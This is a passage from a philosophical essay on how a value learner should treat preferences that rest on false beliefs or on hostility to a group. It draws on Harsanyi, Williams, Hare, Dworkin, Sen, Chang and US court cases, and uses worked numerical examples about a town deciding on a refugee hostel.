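0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1

and she runs. In fact running will not cure her. If she learned this at the start, running would be worth −2 and she would stop. But suppose that after a year she has come to enjoy it, and that the enjoyment is worth 3. Running is then worth 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 to her while she keeps the false belief, and 3 − 2 = 1 after she gives it up. She would go on running, though less keenly.

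It makes more sense to test a preference by correcting the belief now, while holding the rest of the person fixed, including their experiences and acquired tastes, than by asking whether they would have the preference if they had never held the belief. The preference rests on the false belief if the person would drop or reverse it after the correction. By this test, the woman's preference for running rests on a false belief at first but stops doing so during the year. A test based on origins would still count her preference as mistaken, because without the belief she would never have started running. That test would also imply that a happy marriage rests on a mistake if the couple met because one of them misread a train timetable.

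This counterfactual test has to correct all of a person's relevant errors together. Suppose a resident would gain 2 from the refugee hostel, but groundless fears about crime and house prices each subtract 3, for a total of −4. Correcting either fear alone leaves the total at −1, so the resident still opposes the hostel and neither fear seems to make a difference. Correcting both raises the total to 2, and the resident supports the hostel.

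The test also needs a time limit. Harsanyi held that people's drives weaken when acting on them brings frustration, so a preference that survives the correction of a false belief today may still fade within months. Facts about the person can show how fast the preference would fade, but not how long a learner should wait before treating it as settled.

### People who would rather keep a belief

Some preferences concern a person's own beliefs. Imagine a believer in a false religion who wants to keep their faith for life. They avoid certain sceptical arguments, but are sure that God would prevent any doubt if they examined those arguments. When asked, the believer says that they want to know the truth and that they do not want to doubt God. These answers conflict only because the faith is false, and the believer could not recognise the conflict without already doubting.

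Harsanyi thought that people want real love and success, not an illusion of them, even if they could never tell the difference. In his view, a person's own informed preferences should determine how much pleasures based on false information count. He thought informed people would normally not want to be wrong about something important, but he allowed for exceptions. A religious believer may be an exception, depending on why they want to keep believing. If they want to only because they think God requires it, the wish would disappear with the faith. But someone who valued the comfort of believing, or loved a family and congregation that share the belief, might wish after losing their faith that nobody had ever raised the subject.

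People differ in how much they will give up to see things clearly. Harsanyi mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. Harsanyi presumed that most patients would choose the painkillers, but thought others should accept either decision if the patient had considered it carefully. A value learner can often help people without forcing such a choice on them. For example, it can recommend a doctor to someone who is praying to recover without saying anything about whether God exists.

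Other preferences depend only partly on religious belief, or are hard to interpret without it. Someone who avoids a food only because they believe God forbids it would have no reason to avoid it without that belief, but someone who also avoids it to take part in a community would still have that reason. A wish that God's will be done is harder to interpret, because nothing can satisfy it if there is no God. A learner could treat the wish as empty or substitute what the person thought God willed, such as charity to strangers. Even if the learner knew that God does not exist, that would not determine which of these is faithful to the person.

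Judgments about honour and purity combine beliefs with attitudes. A duellist might learn that he will probably lose and still think it shameful to withdraw. If he fears that his friends will despise him, his prediction could be wrong, but if he would despise himself, there may be no false belief to correct. Similarly, someone may call a food unclean because they think it carries disease, which a laboratory can check, or because it disgusts them, and the disgust can persist even if tests find nothing.

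These examples depend on the faith being false. A system that acted as if it were false would be correcting billions of people on a question no experiment has settled. Drug trials and crime records justify much more confidence than any theology does.

### What others may do about a mistake

Even if a learner correctly works out what someone would want without their mistake, acting on that preference against the person's stated wishes may still be paternalistic, because it takes away a decision that was theirs to make. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, distinguishes two views of how to take people into account morally. Consequentialists promote something on a person's behalf, usually their well-being, while Kantians respect something about the person. Medicine A is better for Ron, so a doctor who considered only his well-being would have a reason to slip it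 into his food. A doctor who respected Ron's authority over his own body would explain the evidence and accept his decision if he still refused.

Defenders of correction can reply that carrying out a mistaken request is not always respectful either. In an example of Williams's, someone who wants gin is about to drink petrol, believing it is gin. Someone who respected what this person wants would move the glass away and say what is in it rather than hand it over without a word, and the person could still ask for it back. People also seek correction. Sobel points out that travellers ask locals about restaurants, and that it would be strange to refuse to ask for fear of ending up with somebody else's desires.

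Shemmer suggests a condition that separates these cases from secretly medicating Ron. An adviser must be able, at least in principle, to justify the advice to the person concerned or to someone that person has good reason to trust. Otherwise it "loses its status as advice and becomes an imposition". Shemmer was writing about an imaginary informed self, but the condition also applies to real systems. A learner can show A the crime figures and ask again. If it instead opened the hostel based on A's calculated preference, it would take the decision away from A even if the calculation was right.

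Asking again is not always possible. An unconscious patient cannot reconsider, so a doctor has to act on an estimate of what the patient would want. Paternalism is only part of the issue when a decision affects other people. The A residents' answers help determine where refugees can live, so a town that relies on accurate crime figures is protecting the refugees as well as the A residents.

### Correcting only identified errors

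The standard that best survives these objections is narrower than Harsanyi's and close to Williams's. A learner should correct a preference only if it can identify a belief the person holds, has strong evidence that the belief is false, and has good reason to expect that the person would drop or reverse the preference after learning the truth, with the rest of their outlook unchanged. It should also show the person the evidence before acting, when it can.

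This standard does not correct for most ignorance. People who have never tasted pineapple may have no false beliefs about it, so a learner could suggest pineapple to them but could not count them as wanting it. The boundary between ignorance and error is also unclear. A patient who has never thought about side effects might be described as assuming that a drug has none, and a learner that attributed enough unspoken assumptions to people would in effect be using the full-information standard again.

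If people have the facts right, the narrower standard also doesn't discount their preferences when making money has taken over their lives, or when they have adapted their wishes to oppression, like a woman who no longer wants an education that nobody would let her have. Not everyone would call this a defect. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) argues that it is a mistake to appeal to ideal conditions to erase or replace adaptive preferences like hers.

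Harsanyi wanted informed preferences to define what is good for a person. The narrower standard, which corrects only for factual errors, cannot do that, because a preference may involve no such error and still be bad for the person who has it. It may also be bad for other people, as resident B's opposition to the refugee hostel is, and the standard would leave that preference unchanged.

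## Whether prejudiced feelings should count at all

A value learner that corrects only factual errors still has to decide how much weight, if any, to give resident B's dislike of refugees. Philosophers have mostly discussed such feelings as a problem for utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. Prejudice is a hard case for utilitarians because they traditionally count every pleasure and pain, regardless of who feels it or why.

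### A harmless minority

The best-known test case comes from *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973), a book in which J. J. C. Smart defends the theory and Bernard Williams attacks it. Williams imagines a society with a racial minority that does no particular harm. Its presence is neutral or mildly beneficial to the other citizens' ordinary interests, but they are so prejudiced that they find seeing the group, or even knowing it is there, very disagreeable. Someone proposes removing the minority. Williams adds that trying to change the majority's feelings would probably be slow and ineffective. Removal would be unpleasant for the minority, but if the minority is small and the prejudice severe, removal could still increase total utility.

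Williams thinks the grounds for this conclusion should embarrass utilitarians as much as the conclusion itself. They can reasonably count other effects of the prejudice, such as the likelihood that the majority will treat the minority badly, but he questions whether the majority's discomfort should count simply as discomfort. A thorough utilitarian would not feel this discomfort, or would disregard it on noticing it. Williams finds it unreasonable for such a person to disregard their own discomfort but give everyone else's full weight. The utilitarian could therefore adopt a rule that a pain does not count if people feel it only because they hold views "which are by utilitarian standards irrational".

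Roughly, a feeling is irrational in Williams's sense if it sets someone against what would otherwise be best overall by utilitarian standards. B's dislike involves no factual error, but it is irrational in this sense if the hostel does more good than harm, leaving the dislike itself aside. A's aversion to crime isn't irrational, because utilitarians share it.

Williams argues that utilitarians face a dilemma when a prejudiced majority is uncomfortable with a minority. If they count every feeling, they may have to remove the minority. If they dismiss feelings that are irrational by utilitarian standards, they give up the principle that all suffering counts, and must ignore the distress of decent people along with that of bigots. Earlier in his essay, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives from being shot by soldiers if he shoots one himself. If that is the best thing to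 do before counting Jim's horror at killing, then his horror is irrational by utilitarian standards, and the rule that dismisses the majority's discomfort dismisses his feelings too.

The weakest step in this argument is from what utilitarians would disregard in themselves to what they should disregard in others. Someone terrified of flying may know the fear is groundless and try to overcome it, but they still have a reason to take a sedative before a flight, and a doctor can prescribe one without endorsing the fear. Pain can matter even if the attitude behind it is unjustified. The majority's discomfort is troubling because relieving it would come at the minority's expense.

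### Whether malicious pleasure is bad in itself

Smart was prepared to count every feeling. He imagines a universe with only one conscious being, who falsely believes that others exist and are in agony, and who takes great delight in this. Smart thinks this universe is better than an empty one, and better than one whose only inhabitant has the same false beliefs and grieves. The sadist is happy and has nobody to harm. Smart was arguing against the philosopher G. E. Moore, who thought a pleasure could be bad in itself.

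Smart expected readers to find this repugnant, and he attributed their reaction to a kind of conditioning. A child who got an electric shock every time they tasted cheese would come to dislike the cheese itself. Similarly, sadists in the real world nearly always do harm, so people find it hard to separate their dislike of the harm from a dislike of the pleasure. Smart concluded that a pleasure can be bad only because of the harm it causes. He did not press the point against people who disagreed, because he thought there were always enough other reasons to condemn sadism in practice.

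If the deluded sadist learned that nobody was suffering, he would lose his pleasure but still have his malicious desire, so on Smart's view the universe would become worse. The grieving being, by contrast, would be better off knowing the truth. For Smart, whether to correct a false belief depends on how the correction would affect people's happiness. The sadist also never gets what he wants, despite his pleasure, because he wants other beings to suffer and there are none.

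Even if Smart is right, his example shows only that malicious pleasure has some value when it harms nobody. If the pleasure keeps that value when there are real victims, we have to weigh it against their suffering.

### How many haters it takes

The philosopher R. M. Hare was willing to count prejudiced desires. In his 1976 essay *Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism*, reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he held that moral thinking requires giving equal weight to the equal interests of everyone affected. He accepted that if a Nazi's desire to have no Jews around were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering this would cause, "it ought to be satisfied". But he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had such an intense desire.

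Hare gave three reasons why a sadist's desires would hardly ever prevail. The victim normally suffers more than the sadist enjoys, sadists can often find other pleasures or even be cured, and allowing sadists to act on their desires has enormous side effects. He also counted only the desires that people would have if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. He could therefore have excluded any hatred that depends on false beliefs, but he thought his reply worked without doing so.

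He then argued that imaginary cases in which hatred wins are not evidence against his theory. An "archangel" with complete knowledge and unlimited time could work out the best act in every situation, but ordinary people lack the time and information, and they deceive themselves in their own favour. An archangel bringing up ordinary children would therefore teach them simple principles suited to situations that are likely to occur, and make them feel great repugnance at breaking those principles. Our horror at giving the Nazi what he wants comes from principles of this kind, which are not meant for a world of fanatics with superhuman passions.

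Hare explained rights in the same way in his contribution to *Utility and Rights* (Frey, 1984). In his example, Tom strongly desires Ann, who at the moment only slightly prefers to refuse him. She has a right to refuse even though his desire is stronger, because everyone's interests are best served overall if people generally accept the principle that protects her. A principle against removing harmless minorities could be justified in the same way. But people need such principles partly because they know too little and cannot trust their own calculations. A value learner with the archangel's knowledge would need them less, and the archangel gives hatred its full weight.

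Harsanyi replied to Hare in *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988). The haters' desires don't have to be extraordinarily intense if there are enough haters. Suppose that removal would cost each of *M* members of a minority an amount *L* and would give each of *N* prejudiced people relief worth *h*. The total rises if

N × h > M × L, or equivalently N / M > L / h

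If each member of the minority would lose 1,000, the numbers are as follows.

| Relief to each prejudiced person | Prejudiced people per minority member above which removal raises the total |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 |

In a city of a million prejudiced people, a family of five is outnumbered 200,000 to one. The family would have to leave if each of the million gained slightly more than 0.005 from its departure, and mild distaste could plausibly produce a gain that small.

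Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, points out that giving such satisfactions less weight does not solve the problem. If a learner counted the relief at a tenth of its strength, the threshold in the middle row would rise from 1,000 to 10,000, but a large enough majority would still exceed it. Only a weight of zero removes the threshold.

The arithmetic includes only the harm that removal does to the minority. If removing one group made every other citizen afraid of being next, and that fear reduced each one's welfare by 0.4, the net gain per person would fall from 1 to 0.6 and the threshold would rise to about 1,667. If the fear outweighed the relief, no majority would be large enough. Hare's side effects could therefore defeat Harsanyi's argument in some societies, but the minority's safety would then depend on how much the majority feared for itself.

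Chang further objects that Hare shows only that ordinary moral reactions could mislead people in unusual cases, not that they do. Someone who knows all the facts and thinks at leisure may still conclude that the satisfaction of hatred should count for nothing. Giving equal weight to equal interests doesn't obviously require ignoring what those interests are. Chang also objects that the cases need not be unusual. If a decision about segregation, immigration limits or trade barriers is close on other grounds, a moderate amount of prejudice can tip it.

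Hare later added that in all actual cases it is better to push institutions towards discouraging harmful desires, in the hope that people will give them up. Williams had ruled this out by supposing that the majority's feelings would hardly change. Chang objects that Hare's reply makes the wrongness of genocide depend on whether the haters can change, which is no more plausible than making it depend on how many haters there are.

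### Equal utilities from different sources

A utilitarian might try to escape Harsanyi's argument by no longer adding up gains and losses. The economist Amartya Sen gives the name *welfarism* to the broader view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on people's utilities, meaning how well off each person is. Sen (1979) explains in *Equality of What?* that utilitarians are welfarists who go by the total, but a welfarist could instead go by how well off the worst-off person is. If removing the minority would make them the worst-off people in society, this welfarist would oppose it however many people hated them. But if the worst-off person were a bigot whom the removal would cheer up, and the minority would still be better off than he had been, the same welfarist would support it.

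Sen also had an objection to welfarism in all its forms, which Chang retells. Two people live in a society where person 1 is poorer than person 2. In one possible future, the government transfers some of person 2's wealth to person 1. In another, the government allows person 1 to torture person 2, and person 1 enjoys it. Each person ends up with the same utility in both futures, as in these invented figures:

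| State | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| After redistribution | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| After torture | 6 | 8 | 14 |

A welfarist must judge redistribution and torture equally good, and a utilitarian must judge both better than no change. Anyone who thinks redistribution is better has to consider why person 1 gained and person 2 lost. Sen called these reasons "non-utility information". The political theorist Robert Goodin thought the phrase misleading, because the reasons behind people's wants are still facts about their utilities. A value learner that recorded only how much people want things would not have this information.

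In *Welfarism* (1981), a defense of welfarism against Sen, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng treats the prohibition of torture as a principle that people derive from its long-term effects on welfare, not as a basic value. This explains why a welfarist would ban torture in practice, but it doesn't remove the difficulty if the figures in Sen's comparison already include the long-term effects. A welfarist would then have to accept that the two futures are equally good, but might add, as Smart does about sadism, that people find it hard to imagine torture without its usual consequences.

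### Distress and preference

Williams wrote about the majority's discomfort and Hare about the Nazi's desire, and a person can have either without the other. One resident may feel uneasy among refugees, be ashamed of this and vote for the hostel. Another may want refugees kept out of a town he never visits, but feel nothing if they move in. Hare thought frustrating a person's desire is against their interests even if they never find out. On that view, people who live too far away to notice a minority would still count among its haters, which makes Harsanyi's ratio much easier to reach.

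Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, argues that where preferences and happiness differ, happiness is what ultimately matters. One cause of such differences is ignorance, and another is concern for others. For example, a man may vote for a party that will leave him worse off because he believes that most people will benefit. Ng writes the preferences of such a person *k* as

uₖ = wₖ + a × Σᵢ wᵢ

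where *wₖ* is the person's own happiness, the sum covers everyone else's happiness, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the person cares about others. A society that adds up everyone's happiness has already counted the other people in full, so it should not count them again through this person's concern.

Ng's formula describes goodwill, but the same reasoning applies to ill will, which would make *a* negative. The sum excludes a hater's wish for others to do badly but includes the hater's own happiness. Dislike lowers B's total by 4. Suppose only 1 of that is unhappiness B would feel, and the other 3 are B's objection to refugees living in the town at all. A learner that followed Ng would value the hostel at 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 for B, although B would still vote against it. This does not solve Williams's case, because the majority's discomfort is unhappiness that people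 really feel.

Distress deserves weight that the wish for a minority's removal does not, because distress may fade with time, treatment or a move to another street, while only the minority's departure can satisfy the wish. This also applies to distress that rests on a false belief. If resident A lies awake worrying about crime, the worry is unpleasant even though the risk is tiny. The town has a reason to reassure A, and perhaps to pay for a better lock if the figures don't convince A, but no reason to turn the refugees away.

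When the milder remedies fail, as in Williams's case, the most defensible view is that the majority's distress does not count in favour of removal. Distress gives other people a reason to help whoever feels it, but if it consists of hostility to a group, it gives them no reason to relieve it by imposing losses on that group. The majority's relief is therefore not weighed against the minority's losses, and Harsanyi's ratio does not arise. Jim's horror can still count, because it is not hostility towards the captives, though it would weigh little against nineteen lives.

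The United States Supreme Court took a similar position in *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), which Chang cites. It ruled that a state could not deny a divorced mother custody of her child because she had married a man of another race. The Court held that the law could not give effect to private prejudice, even though it could not prevent it.

Anyone who discounts prejudiced feelings gives up welfarism, since they weigh equal unhappiness differently depending on what it is about. They also need a way to distinguish hostility from ordinary complaints. People who live beside a noisy factory want relief at its owner's expense, and may dislike the owner too, but the noise still gives them a legitimate grievance.

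## Rules for leaving out hostile preferences

A learner that gives B's dislike no weight needs a rule for recognising such feelings. In *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986, Goodin (2010) shared Sen's concern that the amount of satisfaction people get does not show whether it comes from food or from cruelty. He proposed *input filters*, which exclude certain kinds of preference before the rest are added up. He thought people who base decisions on what everyone wants could use such filters without contradicting themselves, because their reasons for adding up preferences also limit which preferences they can add.

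### Harsanyi and the limits of goodwill

Harsanyi's filter, described in an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if the person has all the facts and has reasoned carefully. He argued that utilitarians' obligations to other people come from general goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt somebody else out of spite. In his view, a spiteful person remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". A learner that followed Harsanyi would still count B's interest in trade and safety and leave out only the hostility.

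Harsanyi separated leaving out hostile preferences from correcting mistakes. In a 1977 book that Chang quotes, he described a *corrected* utility function, which repairs preferences that rest on factual errors. He thought an observer could justify the repair if the person would approve of it after learning about the possible errors and the harm they might do. A *censored* utility function leaves out antisocial preferences because an ideal observer would have no moral sympathy for them, whatever the person thinks. Under this distinction, A's preference needs correcting and B's might be censored.

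Harsanyi admitted that he had no general test for which preferences to exclude. The German philosopher Leonard Nelson had distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests but had not given a clear criterion, and Harsanyi left the problem for another occasion. Without a criterion, Harsanyi's list can exclude too much. It includes resentment, for example, which a worker may feel on discovering that a colleague earns twice as much for the same job.

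The list can also exclude too little. Chang describes a white man who takes some pleasure in black people's success but more in other white people's. He bears no one ill will, but if a government counts his pleasure, it has a reason to favour white applicants. B could be similar, since a person can dislike having refugees as neighbours without wanting them to suffer.

### Dworkin on external preferences

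In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called a preference *personal* if it concerns what the person who holds it gets and *external* if it concerns what other people get. One of his examples is a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students. The applicant may favour the policy because it improves his own chances, or because he has contempt for black people. Dworkin would count his wish for a place but not his contempt.

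Dworkin thought people find utilitarianism attractive because it treats everyone's wishes alike, and that external preferences undermine this equality. He imagined a woman, Sarah, whom many people love. Suppose Sarah and Tom both want a scholarship, which is worth 5 to her and 6 to him, so Tom should get it. But if ten of Sarah's admirers would each gain 0.2 from her success, her total rises to 7, and Tom loses because fewer people are fond of him. Dworkin called this a form of double counting.

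H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), reprinted in Nino's *Rights* (1992). He discussed non-swimmers who support a pool for neighbours who swim. Hart argued that each person's preference counts once, so ignoring the non-swimmers would be "undercounting". When England legalised homosexual relationships in 1967, the support of heterosexual liberals may have been decisive, and Hart thought opponents of legalisation could not complain of unequal treatment.

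Dworkin answered that preferences differ from votes. Voting for Sarah uses up a person's only vote, but someone who wants Sarah to succeed can still have all their other preferences counted in full. Sarah's admirers therefore influence the total more than people who care only about their own affairs.

This exchange is about preferences that favour someone. Hart pointed out that hostile preferences do not even resemble double counting, because they add nothing to anyone else's claim. He also denied that a minority defeated by such preferences must conclude that others consider it inferior, since it may simply have been outnumbered.

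Hart's more damaging objection is that Dworkin's rule does not protect people from other people's self-interest. He argued that some liberties are too important to depend on any count of preferences, and that people may want to restrict them for personal reasons, such as their own prosperity or security. The white applicant who only wants less competition has a personal preference, so Dworkin's rule counts it in full. The same is true of a builder who opposes the hostel because he wants the site for flats.

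### Whether a utilitarian can be neutral towards a Nazi

Dworkin later explained that he had meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not the argument itself. His fuller argument concerns a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. Utilitarians can be neutral between people who like poetry and people who like push-pin, a children's game, because they need to ask only how many people want each and how strongly. But the Nazi has a theory of what people are entitled to, which competes with the utilitarian theory that everyone's preferences have an equal claim. Utilitarians must consider his theory false and try to defeat it, so Dworkin concluded that they cannot consistently also try to satisfy his preference.

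*External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) questions whether utilitarians contradict themselves by counting the Nazi's preference. If that preference prevailed in a utilitarian count, it would be justified by producing the largest total, not by the Nazi's own reasons. Chang also argues that utilitarians can reject a theory, try to talk people out of it, and still count the wishes of those who believe it. But they would then have to act partly like pollsters, asking what other people believe about justice, and might have to sacrifice someone's interests to a popular view they consider baseless. Chang finds this position consistent but unattractive. Dworkin's argument therefore gives utilitarians a good reason to exclude the Nazi's preference, but does not prove that counting it is a contradiction.

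The argument also excludes preferences that aren't hateful, such as a wish to live in a society that follows John Rawls's theory of justice, because that theory, though egalitarian, competes with utilitarianism. Dworkin excluded the sympathies of someone who simply feels more sympathy for people of their own race. Such a person may not hold any theory, so Chang thinks excluding these sympathies requires a different reason. He suggests that an ideal observer committed to giving everyone's interests equal weight would refuse to consider an interest based on unequal concern for others.

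### Kindness and moral ideals

A rule against external preferences removes kind wishes along with hostile ones. If some residents want the hostel purely for the refugees' sake, their wish does not count. Harsanyi originally included people's concern for their family and friends in the sum, but by 1988 he agreed with Dworkin that utilitarians should leave out all external preferences, even altruistic ones. The refugees' own interest in having somewhere to live still counts, which limits how much they lose under the rule.

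Chang's main objection is that Dworkin also excluded personal preferences that depend on external ones. Dworkin held, for example, that people's preference for having less of something so that others can have more should not count. Chang applies the same reasoning to environmentalists who get satisfaction from recycling. A planner who ignored that satisfaction would see only wasted effort and have a reason to make them recycle less. The law professors Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell give the example of an opera singer who would not perform for the fee alone but enjoys pleasing an audience. If the calculation left out that enjoyment, the performance might not seem worthwhile.

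Chang's revised rule excludes external preferences, which are about how other people should live. It counts personal preferences, which are about one's own life, even when they come from moral, political or altruistic views. For example, a person's moral reasons for not wanting to see pornography in the street don't disqualify that preference, as long as it concerns their own experience. The rule gives external preferences zero weight because a smaller discount would still let large majorities win.

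Chang's distinction may allow B's dislike to count after all, because B could claim that he doesn't care how refugees should live and just wants not to meet them. *Preference*, an entry in The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy, notes that critics doubt that a clear line separates personal from external preferences. Chang suggests that Dworkin may need to define a personal good narrowly, perhaps as the person's own sensory or physical experience, but seeing refugees in the street is also a sensory experience. Dworkin could still exclude B's wish, because he treated a white man's preference for white company as external if it depended on prejudice. Chang also rejects xenophobia as a reason to restrict immigration, but his exception for personal preferences makes it harder to explain why B's wish should not count.

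When a preference has mixed motives, the harm it would do to other people helps decide whether to count it. Dworkin accepted that people often object to indecent posters out of both taste and moral disapproval, and that nobody can separate the two. He would allow restrictions in such cases if they did no serious damage to the people restricted. Moving a poster could meet this condition, but keeping refugees out of a town would not.

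### Two readers and one book

Filters can conflict with what everyone wants. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) showed that respecting choices that are a person's own business, such as whether to sleep on their back or their belly, can conflict with the Pareto principle.

In Sen's example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers. The prude does not want to read it, but is even more distressed by the thought of the other man enjoying it. The lewd man would like to read it, but would enjoy the prude's discomfort even more. The economics website Econlib describes their rankings:

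- The prude would most like nobody to read the book. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man have it.
- The lewd man would most like the prude to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

If each man's reading is his own business, society should prefer the lewd man reading the book to nobody reading it, because he wants to read it. It should also prefer nobody reading it to the prude reading it, because the prude does not want to. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so under the Pareto principle society should too. Whichever option society chooses, it should prefer another.

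Invented figures can illustrate what happens if society leaves out external preferences. Suppose the prude loses 1 by reading the book and the lewd man gains 1 by reading it. The prude also loses 3 if the lewd man reads it, and the lewd man gains 3 if the prude does.

| Outcome | Prude | Lewd man | Total | Total without external preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
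| The prude reads | −1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| The lewd man reads | −3 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The filter favours giving the book to the lewd man, even though both men would prefer to give it to the prude.

Sen concluded that society should not always follow the Pareto principle. In their introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he and Williams argue that a person's wish about what they read themselves may matter more than their stronger wish about what somebody else reads. The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested letting people trade their rights instead. The prude could agree to read the book if the lewd man agreed not to. Sen objected that such a contract would be hard to enforce, and that meddling would always override personal rights.

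Chang defends the trade by arguing that each man's meddlesome preferences outweigh only his own personal ones. This is a strong reply because it separates the trade from Williams's case, where the majority's hostility would outweigh the interests of a minority that had agreed to nothing. Sen also noted that one of the men might refuse to trade because he believed in minding his own business. Chang accepts that the Pareto principle would then not favour giving the book to the prude. A learner that predicted the bargain from the figures and gave the prude the book without asking could miss such a refusal.

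### The case for counting every taste

Kaplow and Shavell concluded that we should keep the Pareto principle and drop the filter on hostile preferences. According to Chang, they would count every source of satisfaction, including malice and any taste for fairness. They argue that a rule that gives weight to anything other than each person's well-being will sometimes select a policy that makes everyone worse off.

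Sen's comparison of redistribution and torture can illustrate the argument. Both leave one person with a well-being of 6 and the other with 8, but a fairness rule prefers redistribution. If something else raises these levels to 6.01 and 8.01 in the torture case, both people are better off with the torture. The rule will still prefer redistribution unless so small a change can reverse its ranking.

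Kaplow and Shavell also doubt that tastes about other people are special, since almost any taste affects others. A public that loves music, for instance, benefits people born with musical talent. Chang answers that such benefits are side effects, whereas a racist preference is itself about who should gain. Kaplow and Shavell share Hare's view that satisfying sadists will rarely increase total welfare, and add that societies need rights because officials cannot always be trusted to maximise welfare. Earlier, in 1987, Shavell had suggested that the pleasure of battering someone might not count towards social welfare.

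Chang lets the Pareto principle override fairness when everyone agrees and applies the filter only when people disagree. This rule never makes everyone worse off, but its rankings can change abruptly. Torture ranks below redistribution when each person is equally well off under either, but above it as soon as torture gives both people 0.01 more. Economists' usual conditions for such rules forbid these abrupt changes, but Chang thinks those conditions are too restrictive.

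In the hostel case, "everyone" includes the refugees, so B's hostility could help keep them out only if they also preferred to live elsewhere. This protects the refugees from being outvoted, but a wealthy town could still offer poor refugees enough money to stay away, and Chang's rule would allow the bargain if the refugees preferred it.

### What courts ask about motives

American courts have applied similar filters, though they judge the reasons for an official decision instead of adding up preferences. In *United States Department of Agriculture v. Moreno* (1973), the Supreme Court considered a law that denied food stamps to any household with a member unrelated to the others. Congressional records suggested that legislators wanted to exclude "hippie communes". The Court held that a bare desire to harm an unpopular group is not a legitimate government interest.

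The government also argued that the law would prevent fraud. The Court accepted this aim as legitimate but found that the exclusion did not rationally serve it, partly because people with enough money could rearrange their households and keep their stamps while the poorest could not. A town that banned the hostel could also appeal to public safety. American courts often accept a plausible factual claim without requiring proof, so a ban based on A's mistaken fear might survive where one based only on B's dislike would not. Kaplow and Shavell's approach does the reverse, correcting A's mistake and counting B's dislike.

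*Palmore v. Sidoti*, a 1984 custody case, goes further, because it concerns a decision that a judge could have reached without being prejudiced himself. He had taken a child from her mother on the grounds that the child would suffer social stigma if she lived with a stepfather of another race. The Supreme Court acknowledged that the child might face such pressures but overturned his decision. Harsanyi's filter would not give the same result, because it excludes the neighbours' malice but not the distress of a child who wishes nobody harm. An official would be reasoning like the judge if he proposed keeping refugees out for their own good because B and others would make them unwelcome.

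Courts have also decided cases more like the hostel case. Chang cites *Buchanan v. Warley* (1917), which struck down laws that barred black people from living in white neighbourhoods, and *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), which stopped states from enforcing agreements between property owners that had the same effect.

### The rules applied to the hostel

The utilitarian rules use the strength of people's preferences, so the hostel example now needs totals instead of votes. Suppose each of the 40 supporters would gain 1.8, the same as a corrected A resident, and B's dislike counts as both hostile and external. The totals cover only the existing residents, though a full utilitarian calculation would add the refugees' gains.

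| Rule | Each of 40 A residents | Each of 20 B residents | Total for 100 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every preference as it stands | −3 | −2.2 | −92 |
| Leave out external preferences (Dworkin) | −3 | 1.8 | −12 |
| Correct mistakes and count every taste (Kaplow and Shavell) | 1.8 | −2.2 | 100 |
| Correct mistakes and leave out hostility (Harsanyi, Chang) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 180 |

Dworkin's rule by itself does not change the outcome, because it does not correct A's false belief. Leaving out B's dislike adds 80 to the total, whereas correcting the A residents adds 192. The rule would matter more in a town with more B residents and fewer A residents. Kaplow and Shavell appear in the row that corrects A because they assume that people understand how each policy would affect them. Chang likewise assumes that preferences are already informed.

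None of these rules necessarily silences A, whose fear of crime is neither malicious nor external if A fears being a victim. But people also fear for others. Suppose that only 3 of the 10 that A would lose from a rise in crime is A's own loss, and the other 7 is concern for neighbours and children. Under Dworkin's rule the 7 disappears, and A's total becomes

2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5

A now counts as a supporter, although nobody has corrected A's estimate of the risk, and would count as one even if the chance of more crime really were 0.5. Chang's rule would also leave out this concern, so it too would make A a supporter if the true chance were 0.5. Dworkin could reply that the neighbours' and children's own interest in safety still counts. That reply works if the learner has evidence of what everyone wants, but a survey of adults would leave out young children, and excluding their parents' concern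 would remove the only answers that represented them.

Harsanyi's rule can also give the wrong result for A in a different way. A resident who falsely believes that refugees cause crime may come to resent them, and resentment is on Harsanyi's list. If the learner left out this resentment before correcting the belief, it would treat as malice a feeling that the true crime figures might have removed.

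## Whether dislike of a group can itself be a mistake

B knows the true chance of more crime but can still be wrong about other things, although the rules for leaving out hostile preferences treat only A as mistaken. B may believe that refugees matter less than other people, or may feel disgust at people who carry no disease. In some people, dislike also produces false beliefs, and keeps producing new ones after someone corrects the old ones.

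### Whether contempt contains a false belief

Suppose B thinks that a refugee's interests count for less than a neighbour's. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether there are moral facts. Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* defines *evaluative realism* as the view that what is valuable is valuable whether or not we happen to value it. A realist who also holds that all people matter equally must conclude that B's belief is false, even if the whole town agrees with it. If B's dislike rests on that belief, it is unreasonable in the same way as A's opposition to the hostel, and more preferences are open to correction than Hume allowed.

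Realism alone does not lead to this conclusion, since a realist could think that some people really do matter less. The dislike must also depend on the belief. B's dislike reduces the value of the hostel by 4, from 1.8 to −2.2. If *x* is the part of the dislike that would disappear along with the contempt, B's total after correction is

1.8 − (4 − *x*) = *x* − 2.2

so B would support the hostel only if more than 2.2 of the 4 came from contempt. Someone who considers refugees fully equal and simply doesn't like their company has no moral belief to correct.

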